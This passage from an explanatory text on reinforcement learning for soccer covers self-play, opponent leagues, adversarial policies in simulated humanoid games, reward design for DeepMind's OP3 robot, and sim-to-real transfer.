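Littman trained two players with each method for a million steps, one against an opponent that moved at random and one against another learner of the same kind. He then froze each player and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each player won.

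| Method and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

The Q-learner that trained against another learner did best against both the random and the hand-written player, but it never scored against its challenger. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that was perfect against the hand-written player. A designer who tested only against those two opponents would have picked one of the two most exploitable players.

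An optimal player would break even with any challenger, so the minimax-Q players had not finished learning. Their caution also made them slower to beat a weak opponent, as is often true of policies that are safe against the strongest one. In 100,000 steps against random play, the Q-learner that had trained on it completed 11,300 games, while the minimax-Q player with the same training completed 6,500.

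### Cycles in self-play

In *self-play*, a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself or, in a game with two different roles, against an opponent that is also learning. The opponent improves at about the same rate as the learner, so it is rarely far too strong or too weak, but the two may never settle into stable strategies.

Suppose the kicker and the goalkeeper take turns to learn the best reply to each other's latest policy. The kicker shoots left, so the goalkeeper learns to dive left. The kicker switches to the right, the goalkeeper follows, and the kicker goes back to shooting left. The kicker is predictable at every stage, and more training only repeats the cycle. Over the four stages the kicker scores 90, 30, 80 and 40 per cent of the time, an average of 60 per cent, which is the same as at the equilibrium. A smoothed training curve would therefore look as if the players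 had solved the game.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, saw signs of this in contests between simulated bodies, some humanoid and some four-legged "ants". Win rates went up and down as each player adapted to its opponent. Players that trained for very long overfit to that opponent, doing well against it but not against players from separate training runs.

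They also saw training become one-sided when each player always met the latest version of the other. One player became much better early on, and the other could not recover. A player that loses every game faces the sparse-reward problem again.

### Pools, leagues and exploiters

The simplest remedy is to keep old versions of the opponent and pick one at random for each game. A goalkeeper that meets both the left-shooting and the right-shooting kicker can't succeed by preparing for only one of them. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if each player keeps learning the best reply to the opponent's whole history, the average of each player's past policies is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. The latest policy may still be predictable, so in principle the designer should use the average rather than the last version saved.

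Bansal and colleagues compared different pools of opponents in sumo, where a player wins by knocking the other down or out of the ring. Humanoids won 25 per cent of their games against humanoids trained with other pools if they had trained only against the latest version, 63 per cent if they had met versions from the second half of the training history, and 35 per cent if they had met versions from the whole history. For ants, the whole history worked best. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an early humanoid cannot even stand, so its opponent learns little from it, whereas an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring. DeepMind later trained its small humanoid robots against a pool of earlier opponents.

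All the versions in a pool may share a weakness if they come from one training run. Bansal and colleagues therefore also trained three sumo policies at once, each of which played against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three that had trained separately, though training together made little difference for ants.

Training with a *league* also involves choosing which opponents are worth playing. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play in Parameterized Action Space*, Ma, Yao and colleagues trained an attacker against a league of past goalkeepers in Half Field Offense. The program gives each goalkeeper a score of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the attacker beats it, and favours the goalkeepers with the highest scores. The score is the variance of the result, so it is highest when the outcome is hardest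 to predict. It is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when the attacker wins nine times in ten. The attacker's reward was Hausknecht and Stone's 2015 formula, and the goalkeeper received 100 for preventing a goal and −100 for conceding one.

The next table shows the percentage of 500 attacks in which each attacker scored. The three DQN attackers trained only against Helios Base, the open-source version of the Helios team's hand-written code.

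| Attacker | Helios Base | Helios | League-trained goalkeeper | Random goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League-trained | 94.6 | 74.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| DQN | 82.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 24.0 |
| P-DQN | 85.0 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| MP-DQN | 84.2 | 68.4 | 87.8 | 80.6 |
| Helios, hand-written | 99.6 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 99.8 |

The league-trained attacker did better against Helios Base than the other learners, although only the other learners had trained against it. It did worse than two of them against the full Helios goalkeeper, which could make finer movements than any goalkeeper in the league. The attackers also used different learning algorithms, so these results don't isolate the effect of league training. The DQN attacker's performance collapsed against a goalkeeper that moves at random. Ma, Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the coarse set of actions they gave that attacker, although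 it looks like severe overfitting.

A more systematic method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), builds the set of opponents one at a time. It plays the existing policies against one another, works out a mixture of them from the results, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the set. In the penalty game, the set would soon contain both kickers and both goalkeepers. The equilibrium mixtures would be 40/60 for the kickers and 50/50 for the goalkeepers, and no new policy could beat either mixture.

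Training a new reply takes far longer in Google Research Football. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* reports that a single 11-against-11 training run took about 12 hours on a server with two high-end graphics cards, and PSRO needs a new run for every reply. In a 5-against-5 trial, the newest policy's Elo rating rose from round to round.

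A league can also contain *dedicated exploiters*, which train only to beat the current main player and do not have to play well in general. Once an exploiter finds a weakness, it joins the main player's opponents, and the main player has to correct that weakness. Littman's challengers were also exploiters, but he used them to test finished players, not to improve them.

### Kick and Defend

Bansal and colleagues also created a penalty game, Kick and Defend, for two simulated humanoids. The kicker receives 1,000 if the ball goes through a goal 6 units wide and −1,000 if it does not, while the goalkeeper receives the opposite. A goalkeeper that moves more than 3 units from the goal loses at once. The goalkeeper receives an extra 500 for a save in which it touched the ball and another 500 if it is still standing at the end, because Bansal and colleagues found that this made its play look more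 realistic.

These two bonuses stayed in place throughout training, so they could change which policy was best. Suppose that a goalkeeper can stop 80 per cent of shots by ending up on the ground or 70 per cent by staying on its feet, and touches the ball in every save. Going to ground earns an average of 0.8 × 1,500 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 1,000 per shot, and staying up earns 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,100. The best policy is therefore to stay up, even though it concedes more goals. The training objective is no longer purely about goals, which is acceptable if the designer wants realistic play for its own sake.

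An untrained humanoid almost never scores, so Bansal and colleagues added what they called an exploration reward at every step:

| Term | Kicker | Goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | 5 for being upright, −5 otherwise | The same, but the 5 only in front of the goal |
| Movement | Forward speed | None |
| Effort and impact | Small penalties | The same |
| Position | Penalties for its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal | A reward for the ball's distance from the goal |

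They then phased it out, using this reward:

α × (exploration reward) + (1 − α) × (competition reward)

The exploration reward's weight, α, fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 1,000 rounds of training, compared with 500 in the other games. The exploration reward typically lasted for 10 to 15 per cent of a training run, after which the players learned only from the results of their games. The kicker learned to reach a ball in different positions, kick it high and feint left and right to fool the goalkeeper. The goalkeeper learned to follow the kicker's movements and block with its arms and legs. The exploration reward had no term for feinting or blocking.

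Bansal and colleagues call the exploration reward crucial because players could not find the competition reward without it. But when the exploration reward stayed in place throughout training, the goalkeeper learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. In both roles, players trained with the exploration reward phased out beat those that kept it throughout.

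The formula helps explain why the kicker carries the ball. It gives equal weight to the ball's distance from the goal and the kicker's distance from the ball, so a kick straight at the goal reduces one penalty by as much as it increases the other. Hausknecht and Stone had avoided this problem by giving the ball's progress three times the weight. Walking with the ball brings it closer to the goal while keeping the kicker close to the ball.

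The goalkeeper's idleness probably has a different cause. At the discount factor of 0.995, standing upright forever is worth 5 / 0.005 = 1,000, as much as an immediate save before bonuses. But a goalkeeper that stood and also saved shots would earn more than one that only stood. The search therefore seems to have missed this better policy because the large, easy reward for standing obscured the harder one for saves.

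Bansal and colleagues also phased in difficulty. When the ball and players were always in the same places, the kicker learned to kick only from there, and when their positions were fully random from the start of training, it did not learn to kick at all. Beginning with small variations and gradually increasing them solved both problems.

### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested how robust these players were. They froze the trained players that Bansal and colleagues had released and trained a new opponent, or adversary, against each one. The adversary's only reward was for the result. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the 680 to 1,360 million steps that the frozen players had trained for.

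In Kick and Defend, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the kicker missed. The slides for *Adversarial Policies* give the opponents' win rates in three of the games:

| Game | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend (goalkeeper) | 80% | 93% |
| You Shall Not Pass (blocker) | 47% | 86% |
| Sumo between humanoids | 71% | 63% |

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The adversary, playing the blocker, made the runner fall over without touching it. In sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. This worked very well against one wrestler but less well against two others.

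The Kick and Defend result needs careful interpretation because the kicker was not very good to begin with. It failed to score in 30 to 50 per cent of attempts against goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all. Even so, it scored in only 7 per cent of attempts against the adversary, compared with 20 per cent against a normal goalkeeper. A limp goalkeeper does not have that effect, so the adversary's particular positions must matter.

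To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a typical starting position. This runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker it won only 22 per cent, compared with about half for a runner that could see its opponent. The adversary's body was therefore no real obstacle. It won by moving its joints into positions that, when the runner observed them, produced unusual activity in the runner's neural network and led it to choose bad movements.

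The original rewards may have contributed to this result. In You Shall Not Pass, Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 for stopping the runner, but only if the blocker was standing at the end. Gleave and colleagues' adversary received its full reward whether or not it was standing. The runner had therefore trained mostly against blockers with a strong reason to stay on their feet. A reward that makes one player's style more realistic can also limit the range of behaviour the other player learns to handle. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, though, since a lifeless blocker won less than 1 per cent of games.

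### What the defences achieved

The obvious defence is to continue training the runner against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell from 86 to about 10 per cent. A runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. When the runner trained equally against both opponents, the normal blocker's win rate rose only from 48 to 57 per cent.

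A new adversary trained against this improved runner won 88 per cent of the time, so the runner was still just as easy to beat. It had become harder to confuse, though, and the adversary had to lie down in its way and trip it.

Later work improved both attacks and defences. The best attack in *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) won 89 per cent of Kick and Defend games, while earlier attacks won at most 80 per cent against the same player. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games*, Guo et al. (2021) found that players retrained against stronger adversaries resisted attacks better. But Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that Guo et al. did not train new adversaries against the retrained players, the test that the improved runner failed.

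Czempin and Gleave ran that test in two simple games other than soccer. They trained a player against a population of opponents that differed only in their networks' random starting weights. In a game of laser tag on a grid, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps to beat a player trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. All 80 opponents needed training too, so this defence took 81 times as many training steps in total, and adversaries that trained for longer still won on average. In the other game, which has only a handful of sensible strategies, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number needed depends more on the variety of strategies than on the size of the game. If so, the defence would be more practical for a penalty shootout than for a full match.

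There are also defences with mathematical guarantees. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, proved that a form of adversarial training in which the two sides learn at different speeds converges to the most robust policy under mild conditions. *PATROL*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, also presents a provable defence for two-player games. Convergence only describes the long run, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much training a humanoid goalkeeper would need.

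### Three meanings of "degenerate equilibrium"

Researchers sometimes say self-play has reached a "degenerate equilibrium" when the players stop attacking or develop some other odd habit. They use the term for three different problems, and only one of them is necessarily an equilibrium.

One is a true equilibrium of a badly rewarded game. Suppose each side can attack or stay back during a spell of play with at most one goal. If one side attacks and the other stays back, the attackers score 10 per cent of the time and concede on the counterattack 8 per cent of the time. If both attack, each scores 20 per cent of the time. The designer, hoping for solid defending, sets the reward at 1 for scoring and −1.5 for conceding. One side's expected reward is then:

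| | Opponent stays back | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay back | 0 | 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07 |
| Attack | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |

Staying back is better whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is a goalless draw. Better training would only make the players reach that draw more reliably. Discounting does not change the equilibrium, because waiting is worth 0 at any discount factor and attacking is worth less than 0. Potential-based shaping also leaves equilibria unchanged.

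The designer has to change the reward. Lowering the penalty for conceding to 1 makes attacking a side that stays back worth 0.02, so both sides should attack. The designer can instead penalize a stalemate, as Bansal and colleagues did in sumo by giving both players −1,000 for a draw. If each side loses 0.2 for a goalless spell, staying back against a cautious opponent is worth −0.20, while attacking is worth about −0.18 (−0.02 − 0.82 × 0.2).

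The other two problems are a cycle that has not settled, like the kicker's switches between left and right, and a weakness that the training opponents never exposed, like the runner's reaction to a body on the ground. In neither case have the players reached an equilibrium of the whole game, because one of them could still gain by changing its policy. Tests against unfamiliar opponents can tell the three apart:

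| Problem | Against saved versions and separately trained players | Against a new challenger trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a bad reward | Cautious play against everyone, with few goals | The challenger gains nothing under the training reward but may win on goals |
| Unsettled cycle | Results swing from one saved version to the next, and the newest may lose to an older one | The challenger wins, but may lose to the next saved version |
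| Weakness outside training | Steady, good results | The challenger wins easily, often with play that would fail against others |

A designer who suspects that a reward is bad should train two challengers, one on that reward and one on goal difference. In the example above, the challenger trained on the same reward would also stay back, while the one trained on goal difference would attack and score 10 goals for every 8 it conceded.

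A hidden weakness is the hardest of the three to find without a challenger. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, notes that the frozen players did well against various normal and random opponents, and that the adversaries do not look difficult to beat to a human. He recommends training an adversary against any policy whose failure would be dangerous. If the adversary wins, the policy has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that it has none. For example, in one of Czempin and Gleave's games, the attack failed until they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. A good player would have ignored the messages, but the adversary learned to use them to win.

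## Rewards for a humanoid that must stand, walk and score

Thousands of falls, rolls and full-force kicks would damage a physical humanoid but not a simulated one, so a designer who wants to run a policy on a real robot has to care about how it moves as well as whether it scores. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2024) trained a small humanoid to play one-against-one soccer in simulation, then ran the policy on real robots without further training. The paper revises their 2023 preprint of the same title.

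The robot is the Robotis OP3, which is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorized joints. Two robots play on a pitch 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, with ramps along the edges to keep the ball in play. An episode ends with a goal or after 50 seconds. The policy chooses a target angle for each joint 40 times a second, and a filter smooths the movement by mixing 20 per cent of the new command with 80 per cent of the previous one. Fourteen cameras around the pitch track the robots and the ball, so the policy receives their positions rather than having to find them in an image.

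### The reward

Haarnoja and colleagues first trained a scoring skill on its own, against an opponent that had fallen over, and then trained the full game. The weights differ slightly between the two:

| Term | What it measures | Purpose | Scoring skill | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1 for a goal | Task reward | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conceding | −1 when the opponent scores | Task reward | 0 | 1,000 |
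| Forward speed | The player's speed forwards | Learning to walk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball | The part of its velocity directed at the ball | Finding the ball | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interference | Penalty for moving at an opponent less than 1 metre away | Avoiding fouls | 1 | 1 |
| On the ground | −1 while lying down, out of bounds or in the penalty area | Getting up quickly, staying in bounds | Episode ends | 0.5 |
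| Upright | 1 for a nearly vertical torso, 0 for a large tilt | Not falling on the real robot | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Knee torque | Penalty for high forces at the knees | Protecting the gears | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If these weights apply at each of 40 steps per second and speeds are in metres per second, the robot earns 4 for every metre it walks forwards, and 2 more if it is walking straight at the ball. Before discounting, a goal is therefore worth as much as walking 250 metres forwards.

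Under the interference penalty, a player walking straight at a nearby opponent loses 1 per step, more than ten times what the two speed terms add at the robot's top speed. The penalty equals the cosine of the angle between the player's velocity and the direction of the opponent. Taken literally, the penalty is negative when the player moves away, so it becomes a reward. Since it depends on direction and not on speed, a player could gain reward overall by approaching quickly and backing away slowly. Haarnoja and colleagues do not describe any player doing this, and their program may set negative penalties to zero, as anyone who copies the formula should.

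In the full game, a player on the ground also receives none of the positive reward terms, including the one for scoring a goal.

### Rolling to the ball and standing still

That rule addresses a habit that appeared when Haarnoja and colleagues trained players on the full game from scratch, without separate skills. With a reward only for goals scored and conceded, the players rolled along the ground to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the shaped reward, which included a penalty for being on the ground, they learned at most to stand up and stay still. In the 2023 version, players that began an episode on their feet did not move, and those that began on the ground flailed without getting up. Removing only that penalty brought the rolling back.

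Rolling is most likely a search failure, meaning that training did not find the higher reward available from walking. At a discount factor of 0.99, scoring one second sooner makes a goal worth about 50 per cent more. The finished robot walks at 0.57 metres per second and covers half the length of the pitch in 4.4 seconds. A goal scored then is worth about 172, compared with 29 if rolling takes twice as long. A player on its feet can also defend better. Haarnoja and colleagues make essentially the same diagnosis when they call the rolling a local optimum, but they do not report a match between a rolling player and a walking one.

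The task reward is also incomplete. If rolling were the quickest way to score, the reward would favor it, even though rolling could damage the robot's exposed joints and head-mounted camera.

The diagnosis for standing still is more certain, because Haarnoja and colleagues later trained a player that scores on this same reward. A better policy existed, and training from scratch did not find it. The weights suggest why. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward per step is worth 100 times its size if it continues forever. Leaving goals and the smaller penalties aside, the prospects of a standing player that cannot yet get up are:

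| What happens next | Full game | Scoring skill |
|---|---|---|
| It stands still forever | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| It runs forever without falling | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| It falls at once | −50 | 0 |

The penalty for falling removes the incentive to roll, but it also discourages the humanoid from practising. In the full game, trying to run has a higher expected reward than standing only if the chance of falling is below about 10 per cent. A humanoid that has never walked falls nearly every time, so it learns to keep still.

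### Two skills first, then one player

When the scoring skill is trained separately, a fall ends the episode, so the player cannot continue by rolling. This also limits the player's loss from a fall to the 1.5 it would have earned by standing (right-hand column), so trying to run is worthwhile even if it fails almost four times in five.

Ending the episode when the player falls works here because standing has a positive value. In the earlier example, where the potential was based on distance to the ball, the same rule gave an immediate reward for falling, so the player could have learned to fall.

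The opponent during this stage runs an untrained policy, falls over almost immediately and stays down, so the player learns to walk around an obstacle and score but has no need to defend. Training took 158 hours and covered 2 billion steps, or about 580 days of simulated play. The player scored consistently after a fraction of that time, but longer training made it better at anticipating the ball's movement and kicking a moving ball.

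A player that trains only until it falls never learns to get up, so Haarnoja and colleagues trained getting up as a second skill. They took a few key poses from the manufacturer's scripted routine and rewarded the player for matching the joint angles and torso direction of a target pose. The targets lay on or between the key poses and changed every 1.5 seconds on average. Over 14 hours, the player mastered the easy poses near the ground first and then worked up to standing. Because the reward was for reaching the target poses rather than following the script's movements, the player could find quicker ways to move between poses.

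To merge the skills, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a new policy on the full game and added a penalty for choosing actions unlike those of the relevant skill. The scoring skill served as the model when the player was upright, and the get-up skill served at all other times. In each case the new policy maximized

(1 − λ) × (expected return) − λ × (difference from the skill)

The weight λ depends on the player's estimated return. Below a chosen threshold, λ rises towards 1 and the player mostly imitates. Above it, λ falls to 0 and only the reward counts. The player therefore has imitation to guide it for as long as it needs, and is then free to depart from the two original skills. Bansal and colleagues had instead phased out their exploration reward on a fixed schedule, whether or not the players were ready.

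Imitation avoids both bad habits because the player never has to learn to walk under the full-game penalty. It also makes falls less heavily penalized, since the finished policy gets up in 0.93 seconds, for a discounted penalty of about 15 instead of 50. Merging the skills and learning to play against real opponents took another 68 hours.

The two-stage method takes extra design work, because someone has to decide which skills to separate, how each episode ends and which skill applies in which situation. The split between upright and fallen is easy to define, but a split between dribbling and shooting, for example, would be much less clear.

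### Removing the speed terms

Haarnoja and colleagues also retrained the players, removing one reward term at a time. Without the forward-speed term, the player did not learn the scoring skill. Without the term for speed towards the ball, it learned the scoring skill more slowly but ended up slightly better at it. The full-game player ended up slightly worse without that term.

The forward-speed term may matter more than the term for moving towards the ball, because a player can earn it by running in any direction. An untrained robot starts at a random position, facing a random way, so its first steps forwards may not lead towards the ball. The second term rewards only the steps that do, and gives half as much. On such a small pitch, a player will touch the ball now and then, and occasionally score, but only once it can walk.

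Rewarding speed towards the ball can also conflict with scoring. A player between the ball and the opponents' goal has to go around the ball before it can shoot, and it gets no reward from this term while circling. The term immediately rewards running straight at the ball, but this leaves the player on the wrong side. This could explain why scoring skill was slightly better without the term, though such a small difference might also be chance. Because the term is not a difference of potentials, it could in principle change the best policy.

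The term seems to have helped a little in the full game, although one would expect it to matter less there because the player starts with a skill that already finds the ball. Perhaps it helped because reaching the ball first is worth more when an opponent is also going for it, but the effect is too small to support much of an explanation.

### Goals nearby and running far away

Because goals carry a large weight, the speed terms can hardly affect a trained player at close range, but they can matter when a goal is further away. At 0.57 metres per second, the forward-speed term adds 0.057 per step, for a discounted total of 5.7 if the player runs forever. A goal 4 seconds away is 160 steps in the future, so it is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 200. A goal more than 13 seconds away is worth less than 5.7.

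| Time until the goal | Value of the goal now |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 669 |
| 4 seconds | 200 |
| 8 seconds | 40 |
| 13 seconds | 5.4 |
| 20 seconds | 0.3 |

When a chance is a few seconds away, the goal terms therefore determine what the player should do. Over longer periods the speed terms dominate, which gives the player a reason to keep moving when no chance is near. If a player could prevent an otherwise certain goal 15 seconds from now by standing guard, preventing it would be worth 2.4. Standing still would forfeit about 5.7 in speed rewards, so running would yield more reward. If the goal were 5 seconds away, preventing it would be worth 134 and the player should stand guard.

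Unlike the touch bonus in the earlier examples, DeepMind's rewards for running and standing are far too small to make a player keep running instead of scoring when a goal is within reach. Scoring gives the player a reward of 1,000 and ends the episode, so the player loses at most 7.7 in future rewards for running and standing.

These figures depend on how the program applies the weights. If the speed terms apply per second instead of per step, running forever is worth only 0.14 and the balance shifts at 22 seconds. The figures also depend on the *critic*, the network that estimates returns during training, which can represent only values between −150 and 150. If the program scales all rewards down to fit this range, the comparison is unchanged. If it cuts returns off at 150, a goal counts for 150 and the balance shifts at about 8 seconds. Under each assumption, goals matter most at close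 range and running at long range.

This short horizon works because the pitch is small. The robot can walk the length of the pitch in under 9 seconds, so most chances fall within the period in which the goal reward dominates. On a pitch several times longer, with the same discount factor, only the speed terms would give the player much reason to start an attack from its own goal. A designer could raise γ or reward the ball's progress directly. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) does the latter, with a weight of 15 on a goal and 500 on progress towards the goal, although the two weights apply to quite different quantities.

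### Opponents and tactics

A player has no reason to defend against an opponent lying on the ground. In the full game, Haarnoja and colleagues saved the policy at regular intervals and drew each episode's opponent at random from a pool containing an untrained player and the oldest quarter of the saved versions. They found that training was more stable with only the oldest quarter than with all the versions, because the opponents improved without catching up too quickly.

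This is nearly the opposite of what worked for Bansal and colleagues' sumo humanoids, which did best when they trained against versions of themselves from the later half of their history. Early sumo players could not stand. The OP3 players had two skills to imitate from the beginning, which may be why their early versions were already useful opponents.

The return from a given position depends on how strong the opponent is, which makes it hard to estimate without knowing the opponent. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore gave the critic a number identifying the current opponent. The policy did not receive this number, so it had to play well without knowing which opponent it faced.

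To test the pool, the researchers trained other players with the same skills and reward but against a fixed set of opponents. These players then faced the self-play agent in sets of 100 matches at several points in training. The first goal won, and a match with no goal after 50 seconds was a draw.

| Opponents of the comparison player | Result against the self-play agent |
|---|---|
| An untrained player | Lost more often, by a growing margin |
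| An untrained player and the scoring skill | Lost more often, by a growing margin |
| Both of these and the finished self-play agent | Did not win consistently |

The third comparison player could practise against the agent it would meet, but this advantage did not give it a clear lead. Gradually increasing the difficulty was therefore at least a good substitute for training against a strong opponent from the start. These matches measure strength against players trained with the same method, and none involves a challenger trained to find the agent's weaknesses, as Gleave and colleagues' adversaries were. However, an opponent could not confuse an OP3 player by lying in a strange pose, as in one of their attacks, because the player observes its opponent's position and velocity but not its joint angles.

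The players learned to place themselves between an attacker and their own goal, block shots, shield the ball with their bodies and take advantage of rebounds, although no term in the reward describes these tactics. The critic's estimates fit this behaviour. For fixed positions of the player and ball, the estimated return was high when the ball was rolling towards the opponents' goal or staying within reach, and much lower when the opponent stood between the ball and the goal.

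Some of the footwork was also new. In one test, the robot started near the sideline, facing along it, with the ball in the middle of the pitch. It turned, walked about 2 metres, turned again, kicked and regained its balance in ten steps, shortening its second-to-last step to line up the shot. A video on DeepMind's project page shows the robot pivoting on the corner of one foot to turn 180 degrees in two or three steps. The manufacturer's scripted walk stays close to positions in which the robot would remain balanced if it stopped, while the learned walk uses the arms for balance and touches the ground mainly with the edges of the feet.

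In tests on the real robot, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the learned policy walked 181 per cent faster than the scripted movements, turned 302 per cent faster, got up in 63 per cent less time and kicked the ball 34 per cent faster. The kicking comparison somewhat favours the learned policy because the 34 per cent depends on a run-up. The script cannot use one because it has no information about where the ball is. From a standing start in the 2023 tests, the learned kick was about 5 per cent slower than the scripted one.

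Turning quickly was also risky. The learned policy fell in 3 of 13 trials, while the script stayed up in all 10, and the reported speed excludes the falls. Under the reward, this risk can be worth taking. Suppose a goal is 4 seconds away with a slow turn and 3 seconds away with a fast one, and a fall brings the penalty for lying down plus a delay of 0.93 seconds. The slow turn is worth 200. With a 3-in-13 chance of falling, the fast turn is worth about 274. A designer who considers this too reckless would have to increase the penalty for falling, which would make learning to walk harder unless the scoring skill is again trained separately.

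### Broken gears and a forward lean

Haarnoja and colleagues added two terms to the reward because of problems with the physical robots. One penalizes peaks in knee torque above 5 newton-metres, because fast walking and hard kicks put sudden loads on the knees when a foot hit the ground or the ball, and the gears broke. A peak of 10 newton-metres reduces the reward by 0.05 to 0.1 per step, depending on whether the first 5 count, which is about as much as running at full speed adds. The penalty is therefore large enough to affect the choice of gait but much too small to discourage a good shot.

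The broken gears resulted from an incomplete objective. A goal earns the same reward even if the kick damages the robot, and simulated knees never wear out. The torque penalty, like a penalty for jerky movement, therefore belongs in the task reward and has to stay there until the end of training.

The players also tended to lean forwards, which made them faster in simulation but often made the real robot fall. To encourage an upright posture, the new term gives the full reward while the torso is within 11.5 degrees of vertical and nothing beyond about 23 degrees. The simulator was at fault because it let players keep their balance when the real robot could not. In a perfect simulator, leaning too far would have made players fall and score less, so the term would have been unnecessary. Adding it was easier than finding the error in the physics, but it also discourages some leaning that the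 real robot could have managed.

With both terms in place, the policies rarely broke a knee gear, and they scored and defended almost as well as before. Haarnoja and colleagues addressed other hardware problems without changing the reward. They printed new forearms because the hook-shaped originals sometimes caught on the robots' own cables. They also fitted bumpers to the torso, modified the hips to spread the load and limited the range of each joint so that the limbs would rarely collide.

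### From simulation to the robot

*Sim-to-real transfer* means running a policy on a physical robot after training it in simulation. Haarnoja and colleagues first made the simulated motors more realistic by driving a real motor back and forth with a known load and adjusting five simulator settings until the simulated movement matched. They also tried controlling the electric current in the motors directly, but the transfer failed because the robot's behavior differed too much from the simulator's. Setting target joint angles worked better because the motors correct small errors themselves.

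They then used *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator from one episode to the next so that the policy cannot depend on exact values. The main variations were:

| What varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Error in joint angles | Up to 2.9 degrees either way |
| Extra weight on the torso | Up to 0.5 kilograms |
| Delay in observations | 10 to 50 milliseconds |

The extra weight could be as much as a seventh of the robot's own, and the longest delay was two time steps. The simulator also pushed the torso at random every one to three seconds. Haarnoja and colleagues found that these pushes made the policy much more robust and so improved the transfer. They kept the list of variations short because too many make a policy cautious and slow.

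One test measured how much performance was lost in the transfer from simulation to the real robot. Each attempt began with the robot face down at a random spot in its own half, the ball in the centre and a motionless opponent near the far goal. The robot had 10 seconds to get up and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation (70 per cent) and 29 of 50 on the real robot (58 per cent). The difference of 12 percentage points is 1.3 standard errors, so the true loss could be close to nothing or as large as 30 points. Since 30 per cent of the simulated attempts also failed, the physical robot does not account for every miss.

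The simulated result covers only a simple situation, with a still ball and a stationary opponent. The robot also relied on cameras around the pitch. In a preliminary test, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a policy that used the robot's own camera instead. From fixed starting positions, it scored all ten penalty kicks in simulation and six of ten on the robot, where three of the four misses hit the post. *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this approach to whole matches on the same kind of robot.

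## Moving learned soccer skills to real robots

A policy can earn more reward in simulation and still play worse on a real robot, because training can exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a designer rewards fast kicks. Careful kicks send the ball at 4 metres per second, both in simulation and in reality. Wild kicks, in which the foot skids or catches the ball at an odd angle, send a real ball at 3 metres per second, but the simulated speed of each one is off by a random amount, typically 0.5 in either direction. If training tries ten wild kicks, the fastest reaches about 3.8 in simulation, so the careful kick still scores higher. If it tries a thousand, the fastest reaches about 4.6, so the longer search selects a kick that sends the real ball at only 3.

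*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, warns that a policy trained without imitating human movement can earn a high reward in simulation with physically implausible movements. When the researchers left out the imitation part of training, their simulated Booster T1 moved aggressively and tapped its feet rapidly on the ground as it kicked.

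By Ng's test, a fault that already appears in simulation comes from the reward or the search. A fault that appears only on the robot may come from the simulated physics or from the robot's perception. To find out which, the designer can replace the robot's camera with motion capture, a set of outside cameras that track positions accurately. If the policy then works, the problem was perception, and if it still fails, the simulated physics is probably wrong.

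### Learning on the robot itself

Training on the robot avoids simulator errors. For RoboCup 2004, Fidelman and Stone trained a Sony Aibo, a small four-legged robot, to trap a ball under its chin (*Learning Ball Acquisition on a Physical Robot*). Kohl and Stone had already taught an Aibo to walk faster by timing each gait over a fixed distance. Trapping has no such graded measure, so the reward was 1 if a sensor on the robot's chest detected the ball and 0 otherwise.

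This sparse reward worked because a hand-written routine already trapped the ball in about 36 per cent of attempts. The robot only had to adjust four numbers: when to slow down, by how much, and the distance and angle at which to lower its head. It tried eight settings per round, 12 times each. After seven rounds, or about 672 attempts in three hours, it succeeded 64 per cent of the time. It had learned not to slow down at all, although its programmers had believed slowing down made the approach more reliable.

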